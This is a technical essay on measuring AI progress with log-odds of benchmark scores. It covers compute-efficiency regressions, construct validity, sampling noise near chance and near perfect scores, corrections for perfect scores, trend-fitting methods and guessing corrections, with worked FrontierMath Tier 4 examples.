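All of these predictions use a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks to estimate its score on a target. They don't predict when a model that good will appear or how much compute it will need. The results therefore support a logistic relationship between benchmarks more directly than they support any particular rate of progress.

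### Only the target passes through the logistic curve

Ruan and colleagues use log-odds for the target but not for the benchmarks that define capability. Their capability components are weighted sums of ordinary scores, so the method measures capability in something close to percentage points.

Suppose there is one component, S, equal to a model's average score on the standard benchmarks, and the fitted curve for accuracy p on the target benchmark is logit(p) = 10S − 5. A rise in the average from 60% to 70% adds 1 logit on the target, and so does a rise from 90% to 100%. In the log-odds of the average itself, the first rise is 0.44 logits and the second is infinite. The curve's highest possible prediction is 5 logits, or 99.3% accuracy on the target, for a model with perfect scores on every standard benchmark.

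The straight line between the components and log compute must also bend eventually, because the components cannot keep rising once every benchmark reaches its ceiling. The relationship stayed linear in 2024 partly because the benchmarks covered different ranges. Small models scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K but could still improve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while large models were near the ceiling on HellaSwag but still improving on the others. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, so together the benchmarks behaved much like a single benchmark whose questions were evenly spread in difficulty.

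Good predictions from this method show that one benchmark's log-odds are roughly linear in the other benchmarks' percentage scores over the range the 77 models covered. They are only weak evidence that a logit represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

### Regressing log-odds on compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relate log-odds directly to compute, without the components. They ask how much of the recent progress in language models came from more compute and how much from better methods, whether shared across the industry or specific to one company. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

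They corrected each model's MMLU-Pro score for guessing, converted it to log-odds, and fitted

logit(p) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect measures how much models released in a later period improve on those released between late 2022 and autumn 2023, for the same amount of compute and the same kind of developer. The residual contains everything particular to one model, including its fine-tuning and the noise in its score.

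The estimate of β was 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.79 logits. The period effect was 0.702 for models released between late 2023 and mid-2024, and 0.692 for those released from mid-2024 to early 2025. The estimated gain in shared efficiency came between the first two periods, with none after that. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.13, so the data do not establish either that efficiency stopped improving or that it improved at a steady rate.

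The regression explains 53% of the variation in log-odds, and compute accounts for 32 percentage points of that. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few models, so the number of models overstates how much independent information there is. Mertens and colleagues traced the training-set sizes for 770 of these entries back to 211 base models.

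### From logits to effective compute

Mertens and colleagues convert their period effect into *effective compute*. Suppose better methods make a model perform as if it had M times as much compute. Its log-odds are then higher by

β log₁₀(M × compute) − β log₁₀(compute) = β log₁₀(M)

Setting this equal to the period effect, δ, and solving for M gives

M = 10^(δ/β)

With δ = 0.692 and β = 0.789, M is about 7.5, so models in the last period performed as if they had 7.5 times as much compute as similar models in the first. This 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is equivalent to 0.789 × log₁₀(7.5), or about 0.69 logits, which doubles the odds of a correct answer and would take a model from 30% accuracy to 46%.

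At this slope, an increase of 1 logit corresponds to about 18.5 times as much compute, so modest differences in log-odds correspond to very large differences in compute. Mertens and colleagues report that, among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period, which is a gap of 1.27 logits. Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet estimate implied about 660 times as much compute per logit, so the conversion depends heavily on the benchmark and the kind of model.

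#### Why errors in the slope matter so much

Because the slope β is in the denominator of an exponent, the efficiency gain would be 9.4-fold instead of 7.5-fold if the true slope were 10% lower. The same error has a larger effect on larger factors. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers, and a 10% lower slope would raise this to about 95.

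The uncertainty in the actual estimate is much greater than 10%. The standard error of the slope is 0.192, which implies a rough 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.17. Leaving the period effect unchanged, the efficiency gain could then be anywhere from 3.9-fold to 48-fold. Estimates for different groups of models vary even more:

| Models included | Number | Logits per tenfold compute | Period effect in logits | Implied efficiency gain |
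|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The last column is calculated by applying the formula to Mertens and colleagues' coefficients for the final period. The period effects in the second and third rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Differences in the period effects account for part of the range in efficiency gains, but the slope alone has a large influence. Changing the slope in the first row from 0.789 to 0.467 would raise the efficiency gain from 7.5-fold to 30-fold.

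The two errors also tend to reinforce each other. Later models generally used more compute, so the regression has to divide their advantage between compute and better methods. If it attributes too little of that advantage to compute, it underestimates the slope and overestimates the period effect, and both errors raise M.

Random errors in the compute figures usually flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which companies often keep secret for their largest models. For 16 models they used outside estimates, which they describe as substantially uncertain. Their main conclusions held when they left these models out.

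#### How varied difficulty affects the conversion

Converting to effective compute removes one distortion caused by varied difficulty. If a wide spread of difficulty halves every gain in log-odds, it halves both δ and β, and their ratio stays the same. A benchmark with a slope of 0.395 and a period effect of 0.346 would still give a 7.5-fold gain. Two benchmarks whose logits aren't comparable can therefore still give comparable efficiency estimates.

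The conversion does not correct for curvature in the relationship between log-odds and log compute. Suppose the average slope is 0.789, but log-odds rise twice as fast with compute in the range where the newer models score. A gain of 0.692 logits there would represent a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the formula would still give 7.5-fold. The slopes for smaller and larger models differ widely (1.096 and 0.467), which suggests that one line may not fit the whole range. Mixed question difficulty could explain the difference, but so could errors in the compute figures for the largest models or differences between developers.

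Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, but the changes were not statistically significant. Their standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19, so the test could easily have missed a real change of that size. If newer methods steepen the line, they help large models more than small ones, and no single value of M describes the gain.

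*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient. One of these estimates puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold. It attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and the remaining factor of 2.6 is the same for models of every size.

#### Dividing up a score

Mertens and colleagues' main conclusion is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Corrected for guessing, the models scored 30.2% and 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 logits. In the regression, greater compute accounts for 2.9 logits, shared progress for 0.7 and the difference between the companies for 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than other OpenAI models,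 while Llama 2 70B did better than other Meta models.

Compute therefore accounts for more than all of the gain. This result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, but not on where zero falls on the log-odds scale.

The figures of 80% to 90% are less secure because they are shares of each score's *level*. Mertens and colleagues report that compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. Calculating these shares requires choosing a starting amount of compute, because log compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if that amount is about 10¹⁸ operations, but 10²¹ would give about 62% and 84%.

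### Prices in place of training compute

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use log-odds in a similar way, but with the price of running a benchmark in place of training compute. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock AIME exams. Their first regression is

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(p) + β₂t

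where t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price of a given level of performance changes. Among models that offered the best combinations of price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For models with public weights, which any company can run, the fall was slower. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

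They justify the logit partly by citing Ruan and colleagues and Owen, who found that scores rise along a logistic curve with training compute. The cost of running a model depends on its size, which is related to its training compute, so they infer that scores should also be logistic in log price. The argument is reasonable but gives no independent support for log-odds. Mertens and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues for the same purpose, but also show that a logistic curve fits their own data well.

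In a second analysis, Gundlach and colleagues make log-odds the outcome and measure a rate of progress directly. They fit

logit(p) = α + βt

and then add ln(price) to the right-hand side. The first version gives the rate at which log-odds rose over time, and the second gives the rate at a constant price. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a constant price was about half as fast. The other half was associated with models that cost more to run, largely because newer models write much more before answering. The effect was considerably smaller on the other two benchmarks.

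This is a good use of log-odds. Both rates come from the same benchmark and the same models, so flattening leaves their ratio unchanged. However, the result is only an association. Companies charge more for models that are better for other reasons, so the regression may attribute some technical progress to price.

The first regression also assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that techniques such as training small models on the output of large ones may have cut costs more in the highest band. The regression's single rate therefore averages very different trends and would change with the mix of models.

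Forecasts can use estimates like these as inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the price study half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, using a rate of 3.22-fold a year with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The result from Mertens and colleagues works out to a similar rate, about 3.5-fold a year, when spread over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of their first and last periods. The agreement is encouraging, but both intervals are wide enough that it could be a coincidence.

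### Does the capability measure only track size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) challenges the capability measure that Ruan and colleagues use. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning ability. Kearns argues that the first principal component is largely a proxy for model size, and that principal component analysis adds to the problem by ignoring measurement error. If the wording of one benchmark's instructions confuses some models, the analysis treats the resulting score differences as differences in capability.

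To test this, Kearns used results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation in every version of the analysis. In a typical version, a logistic function of log parameter count explained 53% of the variation in that component, even though the component was calculated without data on model size.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, differs in three ways. It converts every score to log-odds before looking for common factors, it gives each task its own error term, and it includes the model's size as a separate influence on capability. The conversion is

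ln((p − c)/(1 − p))

which is the logit of the accuracy after correction for guessing. Kearns derives it from a model of individual questions by assuming that all the questions in a task are equally difficult. This is doubtful for BIG-Bench Hard, given how many of its items Xu and colleagues could not group. Dividing the benchmark into 19 tasks probably helps, but nothing guarantees that the questions within a task are alike.

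Converting the scores to log-odds improved the fit. A standard index of misfit, on which lower is better, fell from 0.088 to 0.062 in models that excluded size and from 0.089 to 0.068 in models that included it. Kearns could not directly compare the likelihoods because the conversion changes the data being fitted.

Kearns then compared the three methods' predictions. He left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the missing task on the 80% of models that scored lowest on it. He used the fit to predict the log-odds of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

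The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A task-by-task paired comparison was not significant either (p ≈ 0.18). One task, in which models use a list of a person's activities to work out when that person was free, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Because the structured model changes three things at once, the results cannot show how much of any improvement comes from converting the scores to log-odds.

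These results also support the original measure. Predicting from size alone gave more than twice the error of predicting from the first component, which suggests that the component contains more than information about size. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that components predicted better than compute. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could explain, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that do well for their size on one task tend to do well on others. Three of the factors in Kearns's own model also correlate with size, and size explains up to 55% of the variation in one of them.

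Ruan and colleagues wanted a replacement for compute that works across model families, so the first component should rise with scale. Its overlap with model size is a more serious problem when someone treats the component as a measure of intelligence, or its growth as the growth of a distinct ability.

### One benchmark or many

Kearns argues more generally that people care about abilities, not scores on a particular test, and that a single test cannot separate the two. Psychologists use many tests and check that tests of the same ability agree with each other and agree less with tests of other abilities. If scores on a mathematics benchmark are as closely related to history scores as to other mathematics scores, there is no evidence that the benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

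A regression on one benchmark cannot provide this evidence, however many models it includes. Suppose developers gradually add more practice questions in the style of MMLU-Pro to their training data. Scores would rise at the same level of compute, the period effect would increase, and the formula would show a gain in effective compute, even if the models were no better at anything else. Ruan and colleagues also note that their method does not account for leaked benchmark questions.

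When Mertens and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro analysis on MATH Level 5, the shared efficiency gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of individual models increased much more, from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Effective compute is therefore specific to a benchmark too, and the 7.5-fold figure measures efficiency at raising MMLU-Pro scores.

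The results also depend on which models are sampled. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models available change quickly from year to year. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Their rates therefore do not cover the type of model that Epoch AI found had improved fastest.

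*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best results developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than average results. It fits a boundary that a chosen share of models should fall below, and finds that an S-curve in log compute describes this boundary well. When the researchers applied boundaries fitted to earlier models to the next generation of open models, the share below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the target on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

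The boundary can stay stable despite a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency on the same benchmark, because typical models can catch up with the best ones without moving it. The estimates of Mertens and colleagues also show almost no change between their last two periods. According to the paper, a new kind of training method or architecture could still raise the boundary at the same level of compute.

Fitting parameters to each question makes an analysis less dependent on a particular set of questions. Conventional methods first predict a model's loss from its compute and then its benchmark score from the loss, with separate coefficients for every benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* instead estimates the properties of each question, so results from one set of questions can carry over to another set that measures the same ability. An analyst still has to show that the two sets measure the same ability,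 which requires the kind of evidence Kearns asks for.

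## Sampling noise near chance and near a perfect score

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of items, so two equally able models can get different scores by luck. Log-odds magnify these differences near 0% and 100%, where each additional correct answer changes the log-odds by more than it does in the middle. A series of best scores often starts near the bottom of a benchmark and ends near the top, so the first and last points, which have the most influence on the measured rate, are often also the noisiest.

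### The standard error of a logit

The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical amount by which it would vary if someone repeated the test with a fresh sample of items. Suppose a model's chance of solving a randomly chosen item is p, and the test has n independent items. The standard error of the log-odds follows in three steps:

1. The result on one item is 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p). The average of n results therefore has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).
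2. A small change in accuracy changes the log-odds by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the approximate standard error of the log-odds.

SE(logit) ≈ 1/√(np(1 − p))

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The items don't have to be equally hard, because the variance in step 1 is the same either way. The table gives the standard error in logits for three sizes of benchmark:

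| Number of items | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| 198 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

In percentage points, sampling noise shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. With 198 items, the standard error is 3.6 points at 50% accuracy and 1.0 at 98%. In logits, the standard error more than triples over the same range. When accuracy is high, np(1 − p) is close to the expected number of errors, so a model that makes about four errors has a standard error of about half a logit, whether the benchmark has 43 items or 198.

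Sampling noise is large compared with many of the gains people want to measure. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 0.18 logits between September and November 2026. If each score came from a separate sample of 120 tasks, the standard error of that gain would be about 0.62 logits.

The approximation fails when the expected number of errors, or of successes, is only a few. With 43 items and a true accuracy of 98%, a model makes 0.86 errors on average and gets a perfect score in 42% of tests. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the 1.09 in the table doesn't describe how the results would vary.

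The formula for accuracy is also unreliable on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when n is large. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When the measured accuracy is 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width, which implies complete certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that performed well in their simulations, the *Wilson interval* and a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. An analyst can convert either interval to logits by converting its endpoints.

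The usual standard error also assumes that answers are independent, and adding more items doesn't make them so. Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors that allow for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the corrected standard error was about three times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

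### FrontierMath Tier 4

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 for the model, the GPT-6 of the ARC-AGI-2 series. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, two are public and scores normally cover the other 41. Solving 40 of 41 gives 97.6%, whereas 42 of 43 would give 97.7%, so the model probably missed one problem.

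The log-odds are then ln(40/1) = 3.69, with a standard error of 1.01. The simple 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.7 logits, or 85% to 99.7% accuracy. The Wilson interval is similar, at 87.4% to 99.6%. The usual formula, applied directly to accuracy, gives an upper limit of 102%.

On the full set of 43 problems, going from 41 correct to 42 adds 0.72 logits, while going from 21 to 22 adds 0.09. A lucky guess, a timeout or a formatting mistake therefore has about eight times as much effect on measured progress near the top as in the middle. Two reports about the same model can also differ. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% on Tier 4 in OpenAI's table but 90.2% in henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. These scores match 36 and 37 problems correct out of 41, a difference of 0.25 logits.

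OpenAI also notes that its scores are the best results across effort settings, which control how long the model thinks. Taking the best of several noisy results biases the score upward. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 41 problems at every setting. It will solve at least 40 of them in about 39% of single runs, but the best of three independent runs will reach 40 about 77% of the time.

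Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated. As henry explains, this means that each problem has been solved at least once by an AI system, counting all models and attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, but no single model necessarily has a perfect score. The number of problems solved this way can only rise as people run more tests, even if the models stay the same, so an analyst shouldn't enter it as 100% accuracy in a series of scores from single runs.

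### Scores near chance

On multiple-choice benchmarks, sampling noise becomes a problem just above the chance level instead of just above zero. Suppose a model has an expected accuracy of 27% on 198 four-option items, the size of GPQA Diamond. Chance correction lowers this accuracy to 2.7%. It also divides the standard error by 0.75, raising it from 3.2 to 4.2 percentage points, which is more than the corrected score. In about a quarter of repeat tests, the model would score below 25%, making its corrected accuracy negative and its log-odds undefined.

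Relative to the raw log-odds, the correction multiplies the standard error by p(1 − c)/(p − c), where c is the chance level. This factor is close to 1 at high accuracies but grows without limit as accuracy approaches chance. For 198 four-option items, the results are:

| Expected accuracy | After correction | Corrected log-odds | Approximate standard error | Repeat tests with no log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
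| 27% | 2.7% | −3.60 | 1.62 | About 1 in 4 |
| 30% | 6.7% | −2.64 | 0.70 | About 1 in 16 |
| 40% | 20.0% | −1.39 | 0.29 | Almost none |
| 50% | 33.3% | −0.69 | 0.21 | Almost none |

The standard error in the first row is nominal, because the approximation fails when a quarter of the results are unusable. The corrected log-odds of a score this close to chance contain almost no information about how far the model is above chance.

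Leaving out the unusable scores biases the trend. Near chance, the models that remain are the ones that got lucky, so the series starts too high. Near the top, leaving out perfect scores removes the lucky results. A model with a true accuracy of 98% on 43 items would average 96.6% on the tests in which it made at least one error, so the series ends too low. Both biases make progress look slower than it was.

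### Corrections for 0% and 100%

To keep a perfect score in the series, an analyst has to replace it with something finite. One option is to add half a success and half a failure to every score. If a model solves S of n items, its corrected log-odds are

ln((S + ½)/(n − S + ½))

Another correction is *clipping*, which lowers any accuracy above a chosen limit to that limit and raises any accuracy below a lower limit to that limit. For a model that solves 43 items out of 43, adding halves gives 4.47 logits, clipping at 99% gives 4.60 and clipping at 99.9% gives 6.91. Raising the clipping limit by 0.9 percentage points therefore adds 2.3 logits to the model's score.

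The adjustment used for perfect scores can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose the best models at six-month intervals solve 36, 42 and 43 items out of 43. With clipping at 99%, the gain falls by more than half, from 2.10 logits in the first half-year to 0.86 in the second. With clipping at 99.9%, it rises by half, from 2.10 to 3.17. Adding half an item to both the correct and incorrect counts changes all three scores and gives gains of 1.76 and 1.12.

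None of these corrections is accurate everywhere. The table below gives each method's average result over many tests on 43 items, for models with true accuracies of 98% and 99.5%:

| Correction | 43 out of 43 | Average at 98% (true value 3.89) | Average at 99.5% (true value 5.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add half a success and half a failure | 4.47 | 3.68 | 4.24 |
| Clip at 99% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 4.41 |
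| Clip at 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.89 | 6.28 |

Clipping at 99% works well for the first model only because that model's true accuracy, 98%, happens to be close to the limit. For the second model, the estimate is 0.9 logits too low. The true gain from the first model to the second is 1.40 logits, but adding halves gives 0.56 on average and clipping at 99% gives 0.50. Clipping at 99.9% recovers almost all of the gain but puts both models about a logit too high, so it would exaggerate their progress over an earlier model that scored 50%.

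An advantage of adding halves is that the result depends on the size of the benchmark. A perfect score on 1,000 items is much stronger evidence of a very low error rate than a perfect score on 43, and adding halves gives it a higher value, 7.60 logits. Clipping gives both scores the same value. Clipping at 99% also makes scores of 99.2% and 99.8% equal, even though the difference between them may be reliable on a large benchmark.

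Clipping does less harm when the goal is to predict scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) estimates missing benchmark results from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It clips percentages slightly away from 0 and 100, converts them to log-odds, and converts its predictions back into percentages. Predicting 99.9% instead of 99% is an error of less than one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, the same error would be larger than most of the yearly gains compared in a log-odds analysis of progress.

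An interval is more informative than any single value substituted for a perfect score. For 43 out of 43, the Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues runs from 92.0% to 99.9%, or from 2.4 to 7.5 logits. The Wilson interval has a similar lower limit, but its upper limit is 100%, which is infinite in log-odds. A perfect score on a small benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is above some level, but very weak evidence of how far above.

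### Three ways to fit a trend

With a longer series, the analyst can fit the trend using a method that doesn't require replacing perfect scores. The methods differ in how much weight they give to extreme scores. In each case, the fitted log-odds at time t are α + βt, where β is the rate of progress.

**Least squares on logits** converts every score to log-odds and fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared gaps. It counts a gap of 1 logit equally at every accuracy, even though, with a fixed number of items, the variance of a score's log-odds is about 13 times as large at 98% accuracy as at 50%. The noisiest scores therefore have too much influence. Scores of 0% and 100% still need a correction.

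**Least squares on accuracy** converts the line to accuracies with the logistic function σ, then minimises the sum of (score − σ(α + βt))². Perfect scores cause no difficulty because the gaps are in percentage points. But the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so large changes in the fitted log-odds there barely change the sum. In terms of log-odds, a score near 98% gets about 1/163 of the weight of a score near 50%. Ho and colleagues used this method for their joint scale, with a small penalty on large parameters.

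**Binomial regression**, also called logistic regression, chooses the α and β that make the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most probable. Each score's weight is proportional to np(1 − p), the inverse of the variance from the first part of this section, so a score near 98% gets about 1/13 of the weight of one near 50%. Tests with more items also get more weight. Perfect scores need no correction, but the estimated rate can still be infinite if nearly all the scores in the series are 0% or 100%.

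Suppose a line of models gains 1.3 logits a year from a starting accuracy of 50%, and a benchmark has 43 items. Typical results for the first three years are 22, 34 and 40 correct. In the fourth, 42 and 43 are both quite likely. The measured rates are:

| Method | Rate if the last score is 42 | Rate if the last score is 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on logits, adding halves | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Least squares on logits, clipped at 99% | 1.23 | 1.49 |
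| Least squares on logits, clipped at 99.9% | 1.23 | 2.18 |
| Least squares on accuracy | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Binomial regression | 1.26 | 1.42 |

One extra correct answer raises the rate by 77% with the least suitable method, by 13% with binomial regression and by 3% with least squares on accuracy. Least squares on accuracy looks the most stable because it gives almost no weight to the final score, so it would also be the slowest to reflect a real change in progress in the fourth year.

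Binomial regression is usually the best starting point when the number of items is known and small. Its weights are right only if the scores vary around the line because of sampling alone, but real models also differ in design and training. On a benchmark with thousands of items, those differences are usually much larger than the sampling noise, and binomial regression then greatly underestimates the error in the rate. Least squares on logits is reasonable in that situation if the scores stay away from both ends. For multiple-choice tests, an analyst can build the chance level into the curve used by either of the other two methods, so that scores below chance remain usable.

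### Rerunning a model and choosing the items

Sampling noise has two sources. A model may give different answers when it attempts the same items again, and the benchmark's designers could have chosen different items. Miller divides the variance of a score into these two parts, which also appear in the formula for the slope of log-odds against ability. The standard error of the log-odds, 1/√(np(1 − p)), includes both. If we only want to know how the model performs on these particular items, the choice of items adds no error, so the standard error is smaller.

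Two runs of GPT-5 Pro reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* give a rough idea of how much of the variance comes from differences between runs. The original version of Tier 4 had 48 problems in use. The model solved six in each run and eight in total, so despite the identical scores, it solved only four problems both times. From these counts, variation between runs accounts for about 38% of the variance. The standard error of one run is 0.27 logits for those 48 problems and 0.44 for Tier 4-style problems in general. The estimate of variation between runs is very rough because there were only two runs, one through the web application and one through Epoch AI's own testing software.

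The choice of items can matter more than this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it did not, a gap of 1.30 logits. One would expect access to the problems to produce a gap in the other direction. Epoch AI judged the difference not statistically significant. With the usual formula, the standard error is 0.63 logits and the difference is just barely significant, while Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.07. The warning from Bowyer and colleagues about small samples matters in borderline cases like this one.

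Averaging several runs of a model reduces the variation between runs but leaves the variation between items. In Miller's example, the chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging two runs then cuts the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Turning down the randomness in a model's answers isn't a good substitute, because it can change the model's expected accuracy. In another of Miller's examples, doing so makes the model give its most likely answer to every true-or-false question, which raises its expected accuracy from 67% to 75%, a gain of 0.41 logits. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning the same prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can move it by more than 5. At 90% accuracy, a rise of 5 points is worth 0.75 logits, and averaging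 more runs with the same software would not remove the software's effect.

### Paired comparisons

If two models tend to succeed and fail on the same benchmark items, the choice of items affects both scores in a similar way, and much of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each item and finding the standard error of those differences. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results halves the variance of the gap compared with no correlation.

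Miller also gives a formula for how many items a comparison needs. Suppose two models have average scores on each item that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and that rerunning the models adds no noise. A benchmark then needs about 730 items to detect a gap of 3 percentage points 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, which is more than ten times as many as FrontierMath Tier 4 has. (Miller's answer is 969, because he puts the variance of the differences at 1/9, whereas his assumptions imply 1/12.)

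The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Tier 4 scores of 88% and about 75%, or roughly 36 and 31 problems out of 41. The gap is 0.84 logits, with an unpaired standard error of 0.60, so it could easily be due to luck. A paired comparison might be more precise, but the gap would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. At best, Claude Fable 5 solved every problem that GPT-5.5 solved and five more. If the two models were equally good, all five of those problems would favour the same model about 6% of the time.

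Paired results can also correct for varied difficulty. Under the Rasch model, let N₁ be the number of items that only the first model solves and N₂ the number that only the second solves. On every item, the first outcome is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) times as likely as the second, whatever the item's difficulty. The ability gap is therefore approximately

θ₁ − θ₂ ≈ ln(N₁/N₂)

with a standard error of about √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂). In the earlier two-item example, Model A has chances of 90% and 50%, and Model B has chances of 75% and 25%. The expected number of items that only A solves is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.6. For B, it is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.2. The ratio is 3, which gives the true gap of 1.10 logits instead of the 0.85 in the overall scores. The method needs published results for each item, and it breaks down when one of the counts is zero, as it would be in the most favourable case for Claude Fable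 5.

Showing that progress has sped up is harder than showing that one model is better than another, because it takes at least three scores. With equal time steps, the change in the rate is the third log-odds value minus twice the second plus the first, so the error in the middle score counts double. Suppose the best models score 80%, 90% and 95% on 198 items in successive years. They gain 0.81 logits in the first year and 0.75 in the second, which looks like steady progress. If the three scores are independent, the standard error of the change is 0.60 logits, and the 95% interval for the second year's gain minus the first runs from −1.2 to +1.1. The scores are therefore consistent with a pace that more than doubled or one that fell to zero. Comparing the models item by item would narrow this range, but a benchmark of this size can reliably detect only very large changes of pace near the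 top of its scale.

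## Guessing and faulty answer keys

A longer benchmark reduces sampling noise, but not the errors from guessing and faulty answer keys, because these shift the expected score. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% even on a million four-option questions. If 6.5% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect solver would lose about 6.5 percentage points. Progress is therefore harder to measure near the bottom of the scale, because of guessing, and near the top, because of faulty keys.

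### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to 5% of the items on a four-option test and guesses the rest, and its successor knows 10%. Their raw accuracies are 28.75% and 32.5%, a gain of 0.18 logits. Correcting for chance gives scores of 5% and 10%, a gain of 0.75 logits. The raw scores therefore understate the gain by about three-quarters.

If k is the share of items a model knows and p is its raw accuracy, a small gain in the log-odds of k raises the log-odds of p by only k/p times as much. The ratio k/p is the share of the model's correct answers that it knew rather than guessed. On a four-option test, this ratio is 17% when the model knows 5% of the items, 80% when it knows half and 97% when it knows 90%.

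Uncorrected scores therefore make steady progress look like acceleration. If k, the share of items known, starts at 5% in a series of models and rises by 1 logit a year, the raw log-odds rise by 0.26 in the first year and by 0.49, 0.72 and 0.87 over the next three years.

#### When the correction fails

Chance correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. Real models often have partial knowledge. Suppose a model fully knows 10% of the items on a four-option test and learns to rule out one wrong option on each of the others. Its accuracy on those other items rises from 25% to 33%, its raw score from 32.5% to 40%, and its corrected score from 10% to 20%. The corrected score gains 0.81 logits, although the model fully knows no more items. The improvement is real, since ruling out an option takes knowledge, but the corrected score no longer equals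 the share of items fully known.

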